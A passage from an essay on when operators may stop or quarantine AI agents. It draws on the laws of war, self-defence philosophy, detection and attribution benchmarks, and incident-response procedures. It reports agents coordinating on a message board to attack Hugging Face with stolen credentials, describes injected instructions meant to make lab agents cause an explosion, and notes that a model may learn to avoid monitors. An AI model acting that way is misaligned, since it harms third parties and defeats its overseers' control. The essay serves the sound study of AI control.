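Suppose the furniture maker's records agent checks invoices correctly all day, but when it tidies the supplier file each night, it replaces some current bank details with old ones. On a strict reading of the contribution test, the company would have to stop the agent every evening and release it every morning.

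Melzer's argument from unpredictability is weaker here than it is for a farmer. The company knows when the tidy-up runs, and can run a copy of the agent on last week's file to see whether the fault recurs. Under the idea of a continuous function, the company could also act during the day, since replacing bank details is part of the agent's regular job. If the fault appeared only occasionally and for no obvious reason, the agent would be more like Melzer's civilian, but the company could still block its access to the supplier file while someone investigated.

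The company also has an option that soldiers lack, which is to cancel the tidy-up and put a standing hold on that task while the agent carries on checking invoices. The revolving door is such a hard problem in war partly because an attack on a farmer who fights at night affects the whole person.

This would not have worked as well in July. Some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face briefly and then moved on to other work. Attacking the company was not part of their assigned job, so they had no continuous function in Melzer's sense. But the message board and the impossible tasks remained, so the agents had the same reasons to return. The Israeli court's approach seems better suited to such a case. As long as the conditions behind the first contribution persist, an operator can reasonably treat a short break as part of the same episode.

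The critics' worry about incentives also applies to software. If an attacker knew that an operator released agents whenever they paused, the attacker could make them act in short bursts. An operator could avoid this by borrowing the rule that a fighter has to opt out, and keeping the hold in place until someone has shown that the fault is gone. The operator should give little weight to the agent's own assurance, since the same fault might have produced it.

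### Does it matter whether the agent is responsible?

Melzer treats the loss of protection as a consequence of military necessity, not a punishment, so whether the person is to blame is mostly irrelevant. Philosophers who write about self-defence call a person "liable" to defensive harm if inflicting it would not wrong that person, but they disagree about what makes someone liable.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may kill someone in self-defence even if they are not at fault. In one of her examples, a man is falling towards you through no fault of his own and will crush you unless you do something that kills him. Thomson thinks you may do it, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Critics such as Michael Otsuka reply that a falling man, like a falling stone, violates no rights, because he is not doing anything. On their view, killing him is as hard to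 justify as killing a bystander.

Jeff McMahan, writing in 2005, held that a person is liable only if morally responsible for an unjust threat, and that a person can be responsible without being to blame. In one of his examples, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control because of a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is liable because they chose an activity with a small but known risk of killing someone. McMahan contrasts this with a case in which someone has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. The man is not liable, because he had no reason to think that making a call was dangerous.

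Helen Frowe's *Defensive Killing* (2014) is especially relevant to networks because it deals with people who contribute to a threat that someone else poses. Frowe argues that they can be liable too if they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing and did not take it. This could include many of the civilians whom the law protects, such as munitions workers. Contribution alone is not enough on her view, so an agent that innocently relays a threat would not be liable.

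If the payments agent were a person, it would resemble the man with the rigged phone. McMahan would say it was not liable, and Frowe would probably agree, since the false details matched the supplier file and the agent had no reasonable opportunity to discover the error. Thomson's view gives more support for stopping the agent, because she would require only that it was about to violate someone's rights.

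But these philosophers disagree about when harming someone would wrong that person. If an AI agent has no interests, stopping it cannot wrong it, so the question of liability does not arise. Otsuka's comparison with a stone then supports the operator, who needs no more consent or proof of guilt to stop the agent than to move a stone.

Their disagreement would matter again if some agents had moral status. Even then, McMahan accepts that harming a person who is not liable can be justified when it prevents a much greater harm to others. A ten-minute hold to save €48,000 would easily meet that standard.

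The responsibility view may be more useful when applied to people. Like the careful driver, a company that runs agents has chosen, for its own benefit, an activity it knows will occasionally go wrong. This is some reason for the company to bear the cost of a stop instead of passing it on to outsiders. The comparison is loose, because McMahan was writing about who may be killed, not who should pay for a delayed invoice.

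Signs of responsibility can also be useful evidence. One of the July agents avoided deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the risk, but kept using stolen credentials. An operator can conclude that this agent could recognise one kind of harm and continue with another, even without deciding whether it was morally responsible. That is a reason to examine other agents with the same model and instructions.

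### What changes when nobody dies

In war, soldiers who are unsure whether someone is a legitimate target must presume that the person is protected. But Melzer adds that how certain they must be depends on the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would cause. A hold on an agent kills no one, and the operator can usually lift it within minutes. When a mistake would cause only a ten-minute delay, the same reasoning supports acting on much weaker evidence.

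The principle of using no more force than necessary transfers more easily. Melzer argues that it limits attacks even on people who have lost their protection. For example, if a civilian is guiding air strikes by phone from a restaurant in an area the other side firmly controls, capture may be possible instead. This argument was one of the most disputed parts of the guidance. Some experts insisted that soldiers have no duty to capture an enemy they may lawfully kill, although nobody claimed that soldiers had to accept extra risk to spare an enemy's life. An operator who holds one payment instead of terminating an agent normally puts nobody in danger, so there is less reason to resist the principle for AI agents.

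A mistaken attack in war also mainly harms the person attacked, whereas mistakenly stopping an agent mainly harms the people who rely on it, such as the 30 suppliers waiting for their money. They are more like civilians near a military target, whom the law protects through the rule of proportionality. This rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Soldiers therefore have to count the driver's probable death before they attack an ammunition truck on its way to the port, even though the truck itself is a lawful target.

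An operator could apply the same rule to users. Pausing the payments agent for an hour to save €48,000 would probably be proportionate if none of the 30 suppliers urgently needs the money. Shutting down an agent that manages hospital prescriptions because it passed on a wrong invoice number would not be proportionate, even though the agent contributed to the error.

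## Whether the contributing agents can be identified in time

The contribution test is of little use if the operator can find the contributing agents only after the harm is done. Critics can argue that operators will usually find them too late, and that status and role are safer guides because an operator can look them up in seconds.

To identify a contributor, an operator must detect that something is wrong and find which agent was involved and at which step. In the invoice case, the monitor detected a changed account but did not identify an agent. An operator with only that information can still stop the whole system. An operator who knows the agent but not the step can pause the payments agent, but does not know which of its 31 payments to hold.

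### Noticing that something is wrong

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how well software spots failing agents before, during and after a run. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over several points in each run, the best method scored 0.818 on software repair and 0.645 on customer service. The best customer service score with the finished record was only 0.665, so lack of time is not the only difficulty.

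Failures can also begin long before they show. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by coding agents and found that the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through. In one 51-step run, the decisive step was step 12, but the first explicit sign of failure came at step 35. Seven of the 47 runs showed no such sign after the agent's first edit. These agents failed at a task and did no damage, but a harmful agent could be just as hard to notice.

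The most encouraging result comes from Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these facts into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. From 285 recorded runs, the researchers estimated how often an agent at each level moves to each of the others in one step. If P is the table of these probabilities, the chance that an agent at level i commits a violation within h steps is

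[Pʰ] (row i, column "violated")

For example, an agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of committing a violation in the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated. At elevated, the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The agent's chance of a violation within two steps is therefore 0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07), or about 24%, and within five steps it is 46%. The monitor uses a separate table for each kind of task and intervenes when the probability passes a threshold.

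In 72 test runs, the detection method caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step by itself caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

However, these were single agents working on simulated tasks. The monitor did not read what they sent, so an agent that accessed sensitive data and then emailed someone outside could count as a violator even if it had removed the private details. By that standard, all 31 of the furniture maker's payments might be violations, because each one uses bank details to do something irreversible over a network.

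The kind of task also seems to explain most of the monitor's accuracy. Across all 357 runs that Dhodapkar and Pishori collected, agents committed violations in all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the 157 debugging and system administration tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs, without watching any agent. The monitor did about as well on its smaller test set. Its advance warning is useful, but the result supports judging agents by their job more than it supports the claim that software can identify the harmful agents among those doing the same job.

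### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard test of attribution. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm designed all but one of the systems. The exception, Magentic-One, was designed by people and produced 58 of the failures.

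For each failure, experts named the agent most responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15–30% of them. They averaged 27 minutes per failure, while the furniture maker's staff member has ten minutes.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to OpenAI's GPT-4o in three ways. When the model received the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but it named the right step less often than random guessing would. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, it named the right step in 14.2% of cases but the right agent in only about 32%. The third method, in which GPT-4o repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake, had results between those of the other two.

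Those figures average over tests in which the model had the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it did not. An operator would rarely have the equivalent of a correct answer during an incident, so the table uses only the harder tests, those without the answer.

| Method | Right agent, generated systems | Right step, generated systems | Right agent, Magnetic-One | Right step, Magnetic-One |
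|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, best method for each column | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, with a graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. Its software turns the log into a graph of which later steps reused which earlier outputs. It then works backwards from the failure, attributing it to an earlier step only if the log confirms that the error came from there. A rival method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) identified the agent more accurately in Magnetic-One, at 72.4%, and identified the step equally well.

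This is a large improvement in little more than a year, and most of the improvement on the generated systems came with the newer model. But software still names the wrong step in about 7 out of 10 Magnetic-One failures. Log length is probably one reason, since the generated systems' logs have at most 10 steps and some of Magnetic-One's have more than 90. In the 2025 tests, accuracy at naming the step fell almost to zero on the longest logs. Bakish and colleagues also report that their software came within three steps of the right one in 84% of the generated systems' failures, but three steps is not very close in a log of at most 10.

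A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on experts' opinions about what caused a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's designers inserted an error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses only the multi-agent runs because attribution in the single-agent ones has little room left to improve. The remaining difficulty is therefore mostly in multi-agent systems. Real failures may also be less clear-cut than planted ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a benchmark for cases where experts can reasonably blame different steps.

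All these methods analyze the log after the run has failed. Their scores measure how well software can explain an incident, which is easier than identifying the agent while there is still time to act.

### The first error and the next action

The scores may also understate what an operator can do. Who&When tests for the earliest decisive error, while an operator applying the contribution test needs to find the agent that is contributing now or is about to. In the invoice case, good attribution software would probably name the outside agent or the invoice reader, but stopping either would not prevent the payment.

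*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where an error began from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. An operator in a hurry may need to find only the last point at which someone can still prevent the loss, and can do so by checking which agent has access to the bank account. Poor scores at finding the original error are therefore weaker evidence against the contribution test than they first appear.

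The drawback of this shortcut is that it identifies the payments agent by its role, so it doesn't rely on the contribution test alone. It also depends on the monitor having flagged the right account. If the monitor had reported only that something was wrong with the afternoon's batch, the staff member would have known which agent to pause but not which payment to hold. The company still has to find the original error before the next invoice arrives, but it has more time to do so.

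Attribution software may be more useful for planning. Across all the Magentic-One failures, each of the three methods Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent responsible for the most, though the methods were often wrong about individual cases. An operator could use such results to decide in advance which agents need closer supervision or a faster way to be paused.

### Finding attackers from their messages

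When an attacker controls some of the agents, they may be identifiable from their messages. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a graph in which each agent is a point and each exchange of messages is a link. After every round of messages, software converts the text into numbers, and a neural network combines what each agent wrote with what its neighbours sent it to estimate the probability that an attacker controls that agent. The system then partially isolates suspected agents by cutting their outgoing links.

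Wang and colleagues trained the defence on groups of eight agents and tested it on groups of up to 80. In a group of 65, about 51% of agents were giving malicious or wrong responses after three rounds without the defence, compared with 12% with it. Its accuracy at recognising attackers was mostly above 75%. However, when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and were attacked through their tools, more of them misbehaved with the defence than without it in all four network layouts tested. The researchers also acknowledge that other agents have already been compromised by the time the defence flags an attacker.

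INFA-Guard, the system described earlier that replaces attackers but only corrects the agents they have misled, tries to identify both kinds of agent. Zhou and colleagues call an agent infected if no attacker controls it and its answers were correct at first but later wrong. INFA-Guard estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It uses the agent's latest message, the average of its messages so far, and the difference between its latest message and the previous one, since a sudden change may mean that another agent has misled it.

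The system also uses the shape of the network to remove false positives. An infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbour, so an infected agent with no suspicious neighbours is probably a mistake. INFA-Guard withdraws the flag if

- no neighbour has been flagged,
- the nearest known attacker is more than two links away, or no path leads to one, and
- the agent's infection score, smoothed over time, has risen by less than 0.05 since the last round.

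If an isolated agent fails either of the last two conditions, the system keeps the flag and also flags whichever neighbour looks most suspicious.

The table gives the share of agents that misbehaved after three rounds, in randomly arranged networks running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
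| Misleading instructions, maths problems | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Malicious tool use | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False items in memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard did at least as well as G-Safeguard in every row, and it also helped in groups of 20 and 50 agents. But a system called AgentSafe did better against tool attacks when the agents ran on a Qwen model, leaving 0.3% of them misbehaving, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

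The rule for removing false positives is sensible, but it depends on the operator knowing every link. If an agent picks up false data from a shared file that is missing from the graph, the graph shows no source for its infection. The system may then clear the infected agent or flag a harmless neighbour. Zhou and colleagues measured how far attacks spread but did not report how often their system flagged harmless agents. A defence could wrongly replace several agents and still score well, as long as the replacements did the same work.

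The system has to observe at least one round of messages before it can act, and it learns from synthetic attacks in which the researchers already know which agents are the attackers. It would have little evidence in the invoice case, because the false details look like any other bank details and no agent has changed the way it writes.

### When most of the flagged agents are innocent

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the agents it flags if few agents are contributing to the harm. Suppose 20 agents out of 1,000 are contributing, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 19 of the 20 contributors and misses one. It also flags 49 of the other 980 agents, so only 28% of the 68 flagged agents are contributing.

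In general, if p is the share of agents that are contributing, s the share of contributors that the detector catches, and f the share of other agents that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The next table applies this formula to other cases. The July rows use the illustrative figure of 20,000 agents in OpenAI's evaluation and assume the same detector, which nobody had at the time.

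| Group that the detector checks | Contributors flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, 20 contributing | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| The same, with SafetyDrift's error rates | 19 | 116 | 14% |
| 20,000 agents in the July evaluation, 700 attacking | 665 | 965 | 41% |
| 1,200 agents on the July message board, 700 attacking | 665 | 25 | 96% |

The last two rows show how much the choice of group matters. If OpenAI had known about the message board, it could have started with the agents using it, and nearly all the detector's flags would have been correct. Group membership is a kind of status, so a status check can make the contribution test far more reliable by narrowing the search. But the operator needs to choose the group well, because the detector will miss every contributor outside it.

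A better detector would also help, but it would have to wrongly flag far fewer harmless agents. In the example with 1,000 agents, half of the flags would be correct if the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless agents. For nine in ten flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

A second detector could also check the 68 flagged agents. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 18 contributors and only 2 or 3 innocent agents. But two detectors running on similar models may well misclassify the same harmless behaviour, and the second check would then remove few of the false positives.

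Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many harmless agents over a long task if it checks them repeatedly. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard examine every agent after each round. If each check had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless agent, about 40% of harmless agents would be flagged at least once in ten rounds. The real figure would probably be lower, because a detector tends to misjudge the same agents repeatedly.

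### Records instead of guesses

Defenders of the contribution test can reasonably reply that a provenance record shows which agent used what, whereas much of this software has to infer what happened from messages or from an agent's general behaviour. Once an entry is known to be false, Airlock looks up the tasks that used it. The furniture maker could find the suspicious payment in the same way, without a detector that scores every agent. The lookup would not flag an unrelated agent merely because its messages looked odd.

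*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents an attribution benchmark with fuller records of each run than Who&When provides. The low scores on Who&When may therefore be partly due to its logs, and operators can keep better ones.

But a provenance record does not show which entry is false, so a monitor or a person has to notice the problem first. That was fairly easy in the invoice case, because a changed bank account is a well-known warning sign. A wrong delivery date or a slightly inflated price could pass through the same network without anyone asking where it came from.

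The record also covers only the channels the operator thought to record. In July, a log of the approved channels would have missed the agents' message board. In that log, an agent taking orders from a coordinator could have looked much the same as one working alone on an impossible task.

Records also usually cover only one operator's systems. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose agents were attacking it. The furniture maker's records begin when the invoice arrives. They can show which of its own agents used the false details, but only the timber supplier's logs could show whether an attacker or a clerical error put those details in the invoice. The company can apply the contribution test to its own agents with some confidence. Until the supplier shares its logs, however, the company has to rely on who owns the outside agent, whether its credentials are valid and what it sends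 next.

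## What a wrong stop costs, and which test suits which measure

Operators often have to act before they know which agents are contributing to the harm, so they sometimes choose wrongly. An operator who leaves a contributing agent running lets the harm continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June when they advised against stopping a suspicious run. An operator who stops a harmless agent loses its work and may cut off a service that people need. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) warns that operators who cannot tell how far an incident extends may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises operators to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and what they could lose by doing nothing.

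### When stopping is worth the risk

Suppose another invoice from the timber supplier, for €32,000, is due the next morning. If the new bank details are false, the payments agent will lose the furniture maker €80,000 over the two days. But suppliers sometimes change banks, so the monitor's alert may be a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that the agent is contributing to harm. H is the harm that a stop would avert if the agent is contributing, and C is the cost of the stop if it isn't. Stopping the agent has an expected benefit of pH and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile if

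pH > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, or

p > C/(C + H)

Holding the agent for a few hours might cost €1,000. With H at €80,000, the hold is worthwhile if p is above 1,000/81,000, or about 1.2%. Terminating the agent might cost €20,000, because the company would lose the agent's records of unfinished payments and have to pay suppliers by hand until it had a replacement. Termination is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 20,000/100,000, or 20%.

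These thresholds compare each measure with doing nothing, but the company also has to compare the measures with each other. If a hold and a termination would both save the full €80,000, there is no reason to terminate, because a mistaken hold costs less. Suppose the hold would lapse overnight and save only the first €48,000. Termination would then save €32,000 more than the hold if the details are false and cost €19,000 more if they are genuine. The company should prefer termination only if p is above 19,000/51,000, or about 37%.

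The thresholds also rise if the measure doesn't work well. In the smart-home test, cutting off the planner prevented only about 15% of the wrong lamp commands. If a stop averted 15% of the €80,000, the threshold would be 7.7% for the hold and 62.5% for the termination.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that stopping a contributing agent costs nothing. But the payments agent also has 30 correct payments to make, and a stop delays them whether or not the new details are false. If the cost is the same in both cases, the condition becomes pH > C. This raises the threshold for termination from 20% to 25% and barely changes the one for the hold.

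An operator who applies the rule to one agent at a time can also make mistakes. In the earlier example, the operator would leave all three relays running, because stopping any one of them alone prevents no harm. The harm done by stopping several agents together may also differ from the sum of the harms done by stopping each one alone. A hospital that pauses one of its ten prescription agents loses little, but pausing all ten could close the pharmacy. An operator should therefore apply the rule to each set of agents that it might stop together.

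Serious incidents can be so rare that most alarms are false, but operators rarely know p, and a threshold as low as 1.2% may tempt them to act on any alarm. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic news report, mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or one in about 23,500. If a detector as accurate as the one in the earlier 1,000-agent example flagged one of those evaluations, the probability of a real incident would be only about 0.08%. At that probability, a hold that costs €1,000 is worthwhile only if it could avert more than about €1.2 million of harm.

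The people who decide whether to stop an agent may also bear only some of the harm that results. If the furniture maker ignores the trouble that late payments cause its suppliers, it will stop its agents too readily. In July, OpenAI would have borne the losses from stopping, while much of the damage fell on Hugging Face. That division could lead a company to wait too long.

The rule undervalues a hold in one respect, because a hold gives the operator time to learn more. One phone call to the supplier might settle whether the new account is genuine.

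### A hold on suspicion, a lasting stop on evidence

These calculations support the view that an agent's status or role can be enough to justify a short, reversible hold, but that lasting isolation or deletion requires evidence that the agent contributed to the harm.

If OpenAI's July evaluation had 20,000 agents, 3.5% of them were attacking Hugging Face. At the furniture maker's costs, that share would justify holding every agent in the evaluation but not terminating them. OpenAI did something similar. It says that once it understood the incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The initial pause was a role rule, since it depended on what a run could do. OpenAI says that securing its research systems has brought great cost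 and delays.

The arithmetic does not fully support the combined view, though. About 58% of the agents on the July message board joined the attack, which is above even the 37% threshold. On that basis, OpenAI could have justified terminating every agent on the board without examining any of them, including the one that refused to take part. Anyone who wants to require evidence about each agent needs a reason beyond the arithmetic.

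Quarantine usually prevents as much harm as deletion, so deleting an agent that is already quarantined adds almost no benefit, and even a small chance of destroying useful work or evidence outweighs it. Time also matters. The operator may have only an agent's model version to go on in the first ten minutes, but if that is still all they have after a week, they have either not investigated or found nothing.

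Some permanent measures do little harm, however. If someone has stolen an agent's key, the company should revoke the key for good, because it can easily issue a new one. Some short holds can also do a lot of harm. A hospital can restart a prescription agent after an hour, but a patient may have needed the medicine before then. If a wrong hold would cost €40,000 and a correct one would avert €80,000 of harm, the hold is justified only when the chance of that harm is above one in three. The agent's status alone would rarely be enough to show this.

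### Holds that last too long or come too often

Operators may not keep holds short. A manager who lifts a hold may be blamed if something goes wrong, while other people often bear the cost of leaving it in place. After 20 days at €1,000 a day, a hold has cost as much as the termination. Even justified emergency stops can last a long time, as the grounding of the 737 MAX did.

It would help if holds ended automatically unless someone renewed them and gave a reason. Managers might still renew them out of habit, so the person who renews a hold should probably not be the one who ordered it.

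Check Point, a security company, warns that users may start to evade safeguards that interrupt their work too readily, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. A stopped agent can leave a software migration or a customer's request half finished. If users respond by running agents outside their company's controls, the operator may be unable to stop those agents when it needs to.

False alarms can be less disruptive if users are able to overrule them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. But a user in a hurry may resume work that ought to stay paused.

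### The security tax

Operators can also try to reduce the need for stops by preparing agents to resist bad instructions. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a project manager and an engineer that controlled a robot. Once the agents had begun a normal research task, the researchers sent one of the other five an instruction designed to make the robot cause an explosion. The agent could ignore the instruction, obey it or pass it on.

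The researchers tried four defences and applied each one to all the agents. Two were safety instructions in the agents' prompts, and two were "vaccines", false memories of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each kind had a passive version, which taught agents only to refuse, and an active version, which also taught them to work against the spread of the malicious instruction, for example by warning other agents.

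| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

Each figure covers 180 runs, 36 on each of five OpenAI models. Active vaccines reduced explosions from 42 to 18, only five fewer than with passive instructions. Results varied considerably by model. With GPT-4o mini, half of the undefended runs ended in an explosion. Passive vaccines did not change that share, while active vaccines reduced it to 13.9%.

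Peigné and colleagues tested how the defences affected cooperation by giving agents harmless but unusual instructions in 5,400 trials. Defended agents tended to cooperate less, and with some models the safest agents were also the most suspicious of ordinary requests. The researchers call this a potential trade-off, and a test that only counted explosions would not have detected it.

Every run in the laboratory included an attack, whereas in a real network suspicious agents would also cause problems when there was no attack. If one in every 1,000 runs included an attack, active vaccines would prevent about one explosion per 7,500 runs, while making agents less cooperative in all of them. That could still be worthwhile in a laboratory with explosive chemicals, but it would be harder to justify in an office. The models all date from 2024, so newer ones might give different results.

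Check Point has since tested a gentler method, which it calls steering. Software compares each action an agent plans with the agent's original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe alternative. ETN reports that in the company's own research tests, steering stopped attacks about as well as simple blocking, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no safeguards. Check Point still recommends an immediate automatic stop if an attacker has taken over an agent, because humans respond too slowly.

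Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use about 20% as much as the model activity they monitor, according to SecurityWeek.

### What current procedures imply

Companies and governments have published procedures that imply one or more of the three tests without naming them. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* gives customers steps for quarantining an agent automatically. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting each agent's condition. Five other agencies, listed in NSA (2026), back the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published around 1 May 2026.

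On 16 October, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them in detail. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for cutting off research jobs, as Raj reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026).

| Procedure | What leads to a stop | What the stop does | Closest test |
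|---|---|---|---|
| AWS sequence | The agent departs too far from its usual behaviour | Saves its state, withdraws its permissions and alerts dependent workflows | Contribution, with unusual behaviour as the evidence |
| Agent Status Protocol | A supervising program or a person marks the agent as quarantined | Lets other agents avoid it | Status, for the agents that read the mark |
| Six-agency guidance | The agent is missing from a trusted registry, or its job does not need the access | Denies or limits access in advance | Status and role |
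| October guide | The agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take | Shuts down that run and pauses similar agents | Contribution for the shutdown, status for the pause |
| Control Room | A researcher or monitoring system orders a job to stop | Cuts the whole job off from the model | Usually contribution for the order, status for its reach |

The October guide is closest to the combined view. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that the pause on similar agents depends on how serious the incident is, and lasts while the operator strengthens its protections. But if an attacker tricks an agent with a hidden instruction, the agent's actions count as instructed under the guide, so they fall outside its definition of a control incident. The invoice case would fall outside it too, since all the company's agents are following their instructions. During an incident, an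 operator may not know why an agent is misbehaving.

The co-founder of a security company criticizes the guide more broadly in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*. He objects that it mainly addresses AI laboratories, although by his count about half of the incidents there reached an outside party. He also objects that its list of things to monitor omits the credentials agents use to act on other companies' systems.

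Control Room gives every research job an ID. Before the model produces any output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A job may keep receiving output for up to 35 seconds after it is ordered to stop, because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If a job runs thousands of agents under one ID, stopping it cuts off all of them from the model, including any that have done nothing wrong.

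When OpenAI's kill switch stops a model, other parts of the job may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, so a program an agent has already started might continue. CIOL also reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it uses the switch or how many stops followed false alarms, so outsiders cannot estimate how much harm its wrong stops do.

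If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests for model output. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guide likewise recommends that operators have shutdown policies for monitor failures and tampering. Stopping everything without evidence against any agent is reasonable for research that can wait. A hospital that did the same would need staff or simpler software ready to take over whenever the monitor failed.

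In the AWS sequence, workflows that depend on the quarantined agent fall back to a safe alternative. AWS warns that if an operator ends an agent's process without withdrawing its credentials, someone could restart it with the same access. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop were concerned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can use several connected services.

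However, unusual behaviour is only a rough sign of contribution. The furniture maker's payments agent would look normal while sending €48,000 to a stranger, and an agent with a sudden rush of legitimate work might look suspicious. AWS's sequence also saves the agent's memory before withdrawing its permissions, which preserves evidence but gives the agent slightly longer to act. If a payment is due in seconds, it would be better to hold the payment first.

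Under the Agent Status Protocol, a mark set by an operator or a supervising program overrides what the agent reports about itself. The supervisor may have examined the agent's conduct, but other agents only look up the result. The protocol records who set the mark but carries no prompts or messages, so a company that reads the mark would have to get the reasons elsewhere. Operators could use "under review" for a short hold and "quarantined" for a lasting stop, if they required stronger evidence for the second. Gosmar and colleagues present version 0.1 as a draft for discussion, so operators may never adopt it in this form.

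The six agencies say less about choosing which agents to stop during an incident. TinyFish, an AI company, quotes their general advice to plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". That advice supports accepting more mistaken holds, provided the operator can undo them.

### When to restart an agent

The conditions for restarting an agent should depend on why the operator stopped it. If the operator stopped it only because of its status or role, the hold should expire at a set time unless someone finds evidence against the agent. If the agent contributed to the harm, it should stay stopped until someone shows that the fault is gone, because a hold that simply expires could bring back an agent that is still dangerous.

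The October guide gives the most detailed conditions for restarting an agent. The operator should rebuild the agent's software from verified copies, fix any weakness the agent exploited, and check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls work. It should then confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Someone must record the decision and the remaining risk, and senior leaders must accept that risk. AWS also recommends requiring more than one person to authorise a restart.

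In July, OpenAI would probably have noticed that agents could still leave each other messages if it had replayed the June agents' actions before restarting its cyber evaluations.

For incidents during training, the guide adds that recovery should not reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect later. If a company penalised a model only when a monitor caught it misbehaving, the model might learn to avoid the monitor.

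An operator can also restart agents with less access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another incident in September. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

The furniture maker could do the same after confirming the right account with the supplier and correcting the file and the batch. If it replayed the false invoice on a copy of the network, the invoice reader would overwrite the supplier's details again, and the records agent would again report a match. The payments agent could safely go back to work on the corrected batch, but the invoice reader should not regain permission to change bank details until the company can check them independently.

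## Who may lawfully stop whose agent

An operator can correctly identify which agent to stop but have no legal right to stop it. The furniture maker may pause its own payments agent at any time, but the outside agent belongs to the timber supplier and runs on the supplier's systems.

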